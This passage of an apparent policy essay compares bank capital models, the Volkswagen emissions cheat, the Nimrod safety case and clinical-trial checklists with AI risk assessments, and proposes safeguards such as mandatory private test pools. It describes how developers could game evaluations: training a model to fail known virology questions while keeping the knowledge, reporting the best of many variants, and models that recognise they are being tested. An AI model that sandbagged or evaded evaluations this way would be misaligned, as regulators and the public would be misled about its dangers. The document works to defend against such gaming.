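Differences between banks don't show that any of them understated risk to save capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found stronger evidence of such understatement in German loan data. Supervisors approved each bank's models for one group of loans at a time, so a company could have loans from two banks, only one of which had to use its risk estimate to calculate its capital requirement. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default within a year.

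For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical borrower, this cut the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. Defaults were also more common than the banks had estimated. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans if the requirement had reflected actual default rates.

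Incentives seem to have mattered, since the understatement was greater at banks with less capital to spare and where the rules gave banks more discretion. It was also worse for loans that banks made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when those loans came under the new system, and Behn and colleagues note that systematically cutting those estimates would have attracted the supervisors' attention.

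The banks may not have understated risk deliberately. When banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic estimate may offer the best terms and win the loan, which would leave too many optimistic estimates in the data. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but the banks charged higher interest on the loans in question, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Either way, they had less capital to absorb losses than the regulator intended.

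The study covers only Germany and ends in 2012, so it doesn't show how accurate banks' models are today. It is still a warning for AI regulators. German supervisors approved the models before banks could use them, and could later compare the estimates with actual defaults. An AI regulator may have no power to approve tests, and it has no comparable record of outcomes.

### The 72.5% output floor

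Supervisors also tried reviewing the models more closely. According to Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, the European Central Bank's review from 2016 to 2021 produced more than 5,000 findings. It raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models it covered, but substantial differences between banks remained.

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) added a backstop that doesn't depend on reviewing each model. It acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimize their risk estimates when those estimates determine their capital. Under the *output floor*, a bank uses whichever of these two amounts is larger:

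- its risk-weighted assets according to its approved methods, including its own models
- 72.5% of its risk-weighted assets according to the standard method, in which the regulator sets the risk weights.

In an example that Arnal and Lannoo take from the Committee, a bank's own calculation gives 76 and the standard method gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank has to use 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs capital of 8.12 instead of 6.08. It still benefits from its models, because it would need 11.2 under the standard method alone. Banks must also disclose the standard figure, according to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, so outsiders can see how much the models reduce the requirement.

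The Committee also set minimum values for some model inputs, such as the probability of default, and no longer allows banks to use their own models for some kinds of risk. A regulator of AI assessments could likewise set minimum conditions for most tests and prescribe tests only where developers' own methods are unreliable.

The floor works only if the banks can't influence the standard figure. In the trading exercise, one of the floors then in force varied more between banks than any other measure of the same portfolios, because the banks had calculated it with their own models. An AI developer that could write or choose the mandatory tasks would weaken a floor in the same way.

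Even a simple floor takes a long time to introduce and defend. The EU set its floor at 50% in 2025 and is raising it gradually to 72.5% in 2030, 23 years after the Basel II rules. Special treatment for some loans will last until the end of 2032 and could continue until 2036. The European Banking Federation has asked for changes, including a less rigid floor. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, October 2026) reported that Finnish and Dutch supervisors were resisting a French push for relief. It is too early to tell how well the full floor will work.

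A March 2026 US plan would stop the largest banks from using most internal models for credit and operational risk. This is closer to prescribing the method, and Arnal and Lannoo argue that it makes a general output floor largely unnecessary. But banks could still use their own models for trading, and Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported that the plan has no output floor for that business.

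### How companies game prescribed tests

A prescribed test stops a developer from choosing the easiest test, but the developer knows in advance which test it will face. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls more fully during the test than on the road. Every manufacturer followed the same procedure, so regulators could compare the results, but the predictable conditions also let the software detect the test.

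AI leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on shared benchmarks, give companies a similar opportunity. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies had tested several variants of a model to overfit it to particular benchmarks, so that it scored higher on them than its general ability would justify. Even without special training, a company can raise its score by testing many variants and reporting the best result. If ten variants are equally capable and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best score will be about 12 points too high on average.

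A developer would want a low score on a prescribed test for dangerous capabilities. If it knew the questions on a virology test, it could train the model to fail or refuse them while leaving the rest of the model's virology knowledge intact. The published score would then be accurate for those questions but misleading about the danger. Volkswagen did roughly the same thing when it programmed diesel cars to run their full emissions controls only during official tests.

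It may be easier to punish a company for cheating on a prescribed test than for making a series of favorable choices that the rules allow, because the two leave different evidence. Volkswagen's cars contained software that investigators could find, and the cars' behavior on the road could show that the test result was misleading. A bank with a model that understated its risk could point to the supervisor's approval, and a developer that chose an insensitive test could give plausible reasons for the choice.

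Both kinds of gaming are common enough to take seriously. Besides Volkswagen, McCaslin and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which for decades supported its safety claims by using flawed research and funding sympathetic scientists. They also mention Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

### A small mandatory task set

A standard could combine the two approaches by letting developers choose most of their tests but requiring a small set of common tasks. An outside body would write a large private pool of tasks for each major threat, draw a fresh sample for each release and run it without showing the developer the questions. NIST plans to grade models on exclusive data, so at least one government body is willing to try something similar.

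A regulator could let a developer's own tests lower a model's danger rating by at most one level from the mandatory result. Suppose there are four levels of danger and the mandatory tasks place a model at level 3. The developer could use its own tests to argue for level 2, but not level 1. If its own tests pointed to level 4, the model would be rated level 4 whatever the mandatory tasks showed. Developers would still have a reason to design better tests, since a reassuring result could lower the rating.

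The mandatory tasks could also help show whether a developer habitually reports its lowest score. Suppose the mandatory set is about as accurate as one of the five designs in the earlier example, and a reference model puts the mandatory score and the developer's own score on the same scale. In a single release, an honest developer's two scores could differ by up to 22 points by chance (at the 95% level). A developer that always reports the lowest of five scores would have an average gap of 9.3 points, so one release would be weak evidence. Over nine releases, an honest developer's average gap would usually stay within 7.4 points, so an average gap of 9.3 would stand out.

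Running the tasks would be fairly cheap, at least for cyber capabilities. At the average of $10 that AISI reported for an attempt of up to 50 million tokens, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. The larger costs would be elsewhere:

- Experts would have to keep writing new tasks as models improved and old tasks leaked.
- Outside evaluators, who may have only a few days with a model before release, would have less time to investigate anything unusual.
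- Some harmless models would get a high rating. Banks have a similar complaint about standard risk weights, which can overstate the risk of a safe loan portfolio.
- Companies would lobby to lower the floor, as banks have.

A small set would also leave gaps. If it covered viruses but not toxins, only the developer's own tests would check whether the model can help with toxins. A private pool also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, so the outside body would have to vary the style of the tasks as well as their content.

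A less burdensome remedy is for a regulator or standards body to keep a public list of well-known tests suited to each threat, and to require developers to give a reason for every listed test they didn't run. Developers could still use other tests. A developer that knows from experience which test will produce a low score, and picks it without trying the alternatives, would have to explain why it skipped them. The rule would also have required DeepSeek to explain why its report on V4 Pro left out the kinds of tests on which CAISI later found the model further behind.

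The list would need regular updates, and evaluators might compete to get their own tests onto it. Developers could also give weak excuses for skipping a test, such as lack of time, which STREAM accepts as a reason for not checking an automated grader. The standard could accept lack of time as an honest reason, but then not let the developer claim that its model lacks the capability the test measures.

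An outside evaluator could also pick one or two of the omitted tests at random from the list and run them after the developer had submitted its report. Choosing the test with the lowest expected score would then be riskier, because the developer couldn't know which of the others the evaluator would run.

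## When documentation replaces assessment

A developer can also understate danger unintentionally. Its staff may fill in every field honestly and believe they are assessing the model, even though their tests and arguments have little to do with how the model could cause harm. Critics often call this theater. Listing every test the developer ran works well against deliberate gaming, but it doesn't help if none of the tests is relevant to the threat.

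### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe in the fuselage. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Eighteen months before the accident, the Ministry of Defence had received a finished safety case for the Nimrod, with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

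Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part, and few people there knew that the safety case existed. Officials accepted it during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly dealt with. The safety case didn't address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

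The manufacturers spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on the safety case, according to passages from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the report's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave also attributes the loss to poor design, a history of fuel leaks that alarmed nobody, heavier use of an aging fleet, and budget cuts.

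The inquiry blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism", so not everyone involved was simply mistaken. But it also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Someone who sincerely believed that had little reason to look closely at a hot pipe. An AI developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe could easily think the same about the eleventh, even if it can do things the others couldn't.

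### How a procedure turns into paperwork

The problem often starts with reviewers. Checking that a field is filled in takes seconds, but judging the quality of its content may take a specialist several hours. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases looked at process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had told an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

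Medical journals have a similar problem with the CONSORT checklist for clinical trials. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) picked 12 trials at random from three journals that require and publish a completed checklist. Six of the trials needed a specialized version of the checklist, and none had used it. For the other six, the researchers compared six important checklist items with the published paper. Only one paper fully matched what its authors had claimed. The sample is very small, but the editors had both documents in front of them, and Blanco and colleagues suggest that a completed form may have falsely reassured them.

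Staff learn what reviewers accept. If a regulator returns every report with an empty field but never one with a weak test, they will spend their time filling in fields. Reusing the last report that passed is a sensible way to save time, especially for a developer that releases a new model every two months. But a paragraph written carefully for one model may be wrong for a more capable one. Haddon-Cave describes safety cases that all followed the same mechanical format, some prepared by secretaries at consulting firms.

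Reports also get longer, because adding a section after each incident is easier than agreeing to remove one. A reviewer who has eight hours for a 300-page report can spend about three minutes on any two pages, even if the case for releasing the model depends on them. According to Haddon-Cave, military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and their length partly served to justify the consultants' invoices. He also warns about diagrams linking safety claims to evidence, some of them yards long, whose complexity gave readers a false sense of comfort.

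All of this is more likely when no decision depends on the document. If a developer won't move the release date, the people writing the report can't change what happens, and the people approving it have little reason to look for mistakes. The Nimrods flew while the manufacturers wrote the safety case, and kept flying afterward despite the risks it left open.

### What the CONSORT checklist changed

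Medicine has the best evidence on whether a reporting checklist improves anything. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarizes a systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The main comparison was between trials in journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist and trials in journals that didn't. It used 27 measures: the checklist's 22 items, four details about blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment), and a total score.

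Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of the 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant at the strict 1% level on only five. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to report adequately how they concealed patient allocation. Concealment matters because a doctor who knows which treatment is next might steer sicker patients toward or away from it. These trials were also 61% more likely to explain how they chose the sample size and 59% more likely to explain how they generated the random sequence. They described the treatments no better than other trials did.

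None of the evaluations was a randomized experiment, so some of the difference may come from stricter journals being more likely to endorse CONSORT. Three of the review's five authors also lead the CONSORT group. On the other hand, endorsement sometimes meant only that a journal recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors. A journal that checked every item might see a larger effect.

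Complete reporting doesn't make a trial good, however. Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time*, looked at both in 20,920 trials. Trained reviewers had already judged whether each trial's methods put it at low or high risk of bias, or whether the paper said too little to tell. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the other two:

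| Method | Period | Unclear | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the random sequence | 1986–1990 | 69.1% | 4.6% | 26.3% |
| | 2011–2014 | 31.2% | 3.2% | 65.6% |
| Concealing the allocation | 1986–1990 | 70.1% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| | 2011–2014 | 44.6% | 6.4% | 49.0% |

Readers could therefore confirm that the random sequence was adequate in about two-thirds of the later trials, up from a quarter of the earlier ones. How much the methods improved is less clear. In the early period, about 15% of the trials that described their random sequence had used an inadequate method. If the trials that didn't describe theirs had used inadequate methods just as often, and only the reporting had changed, about 10% of all the later trials would have reported an inadequate method. The actual figure was 3.2%. Either researchers began using better methods, or many of those who hadn't described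 their methods had already been using good ones. The data fit either explanation, and the study didn't test whether CONSORT caused the changes.

Known problems became slightly more common for one item, the blinding of patients and staff. The share of trials where it was inadequate rose from 31.0% to 36.1%. A checklist can lead researchers to report that patients knew which treatment they were receiving, but it doesn't make the treatments easier to disguise.

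The overall quality of trials is still poor. *Tolerating bad health research* (Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues, 2022) found that 62% of 1,640 trials in recent reviews had a high risk of bias, 30% had an unclear risk and only 8% had a low risk. The 62% figure is much worse than those in the table because a single serious weakness of any kind put a trial in the high-risk group. The sample included trials of any age, so it doesn't show how trial quality changed after CONSORT.

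Pirosca and colleagues want trial teams to look for sources of bias at the design stage, when they can still remove them. They cite an estimate that easy design changes would have substantially improved 42% of the trials with such problems. A checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper comes too late for this, as does a system card written in the last week before a release. That is a good reason to require the threat model and the decision rule before testing.

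### Certified workplaces had fewer injuries

The evidence from workplace safety is more favorable to procedural standards. OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work, required companies to have certain processes but not a low injury rate, so a company might have complied on paper while its workers were no safer.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tested this with certification records from 1995 to 2016 and official injury data for individual US workplaces. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. To separate this from the effect of the standard, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury numbers changed over time. They estimate that certification reduced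 cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

Matching can't account for everything. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might both apply for certification and fix dangerous machines, which would make the repairs look like an effect of the standard. The result is still good evidence against the view that rules about process produce only paperwork.

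The result may not carry over to catastrophic risks. Injuries at work are common enough for managers to notice fairly quickly whether a procedure is working. The Nimrod fleet, by contrast, flew for decades before the fatal fire, and people took those decades as evidence of safety. An AI developer can't test its assessments by counting catastrophes, but it can count broken tools, grading errors and corrections to published reports, so a procedural standard will probably help most with those problems. It may do much less for the choice of threat model, because a developer could get that wrong for years without any visible consequence.

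### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most AI companies' documents are still far from complete, so the problem of complete documents hiding weak assessments has mostly not arisen yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) rated 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was rated. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, and the researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

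The vague language is more worrying than the missing sections. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For important steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider", which are compatible with almost any decision. Some commitments also became weaker in later versions. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the company had learned something or lowered its standards.

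These scores are only weak evidence of what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues rated whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, and they point out that a company could score well for having thresholds even if those thresholds are far too high. They calculate that a company adopting the best current practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But a company could reach that score by copying the relevant passages from its competitors, without running any new tests. A company with good internal practices and a short framework would score badly.

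Ratings that also consider what companies do can give quite different results from ratings of their frameworks alone. Meta scored 21% for its framework and Google DeepMind 20%, but the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Readers of system cards need to check whether the conclusion follows from the test results. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities, even though the model had beaten human experts on several tests. The tests were easier than carrying out an attack, so the conclusion may still have been right, but it didn't follow from those results. The report was also incomplete. The toxicology studies in the bisphenol A dispute are closer to documentation theater, because their critics accepted that the records were careful but objected that the tests couldn't detect the harm.

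AI companies could end up in the same position once a standard makes their reports complete. Outside assessors wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

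Developers describe processes that could change a release, such as the review by OpenAI's internal safety group. Outsiders would learn more if the company also published how often the group had asked for changes and what happened next.

### Why a formal record is still useful

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted 80 of his inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The authority, a new safety regulator for military aviation, began work in April 2010.

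Even a poor record gives outsiders something to check. The Nimrod inquiry could establish from the record which risks the manufacturers had left open. The journals had published their checklists, so Blanco and colleagues could show that checklists were wrong. The COMPare team could find switched outcomes because researchers had registered their plans.

Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A draft of the framework had also included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. The final version, published a month after the model's release, omitted them. Critics could compare xAI's conduct with its commitments and draft thresholds only because xAI had written them down.

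Written commitments can also create liability. Grok 4 came out before California's SB 53 became law, but a large developer that now breaks its own framework could face a penalty. Stelling and colleagues caution that what legally counts as breaking a framework is still unclear, and vaguer wording makes a violation harder to prove.

These benefits mostly come after the fact. The Nimrod records helped investigators explain the fire, but they would have been far more useful to someone with the authority to ground the aircraft in 2005. A standard should therefore name a person who must read the assessment before release and can delay the release because of it.

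### Signs that a document affects decisions

The clearest sign that an assessment is more than paperwork is a costly decision that the developer can trace to a particular result, such as delaying a release, restricting access or adding safeguards. A delay costs revenue, so a company is unlikely to delay a release just for show. But companies also delay products because of bugs or a shortage of computing power, so the developer should record which result led to the decision and show that the result came first.

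A changed conclusion is also good evidence, particularly if readers can see both versions. Raising a model's risk level after a reviewer objected shows that the review mattered, while a correction to a token limit shows only that somebody is maintaining the document. METR's appendix on the changes between its two reviews of an Anthropic risk report lets readers look for changed conclusions.

Outsiders can also count how often assessments changed a developer's plans over several releases. Suppose a working process would change the plan for one release in four. The chance that eight releases in a row would go ahead as planned is then 0.75⁸, or about 10%. Such a run could mean that the assessments were only for show, but the models may also have been harmless, or the developer may have fixed problems before the formal assessment began. The developer should be able to say which explanation applies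 and give examples.

Other signs of a working process are visible inside the company. Each unresolved risk has an owner and a deadline, and serious risks delay the release. The people who ran the tests have read the report and agree with its conclusion, or the report includes their reasons for disagreeing. People also return to the records when something new comes up, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test runs for unauthorized access to real systems.

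An auditor could test the review process by planting a mistake in a draft, with the agreement of one senior manager who would remove it before publication. The draft might conclude that the model lacks a skill because it scored below the best expert in the world, or cite a test of chemistry knowledge as evidence about viruses. If every reviewer approved the draft with the mistake in it, the developer would know that they were only checking whether the fields were filled in.
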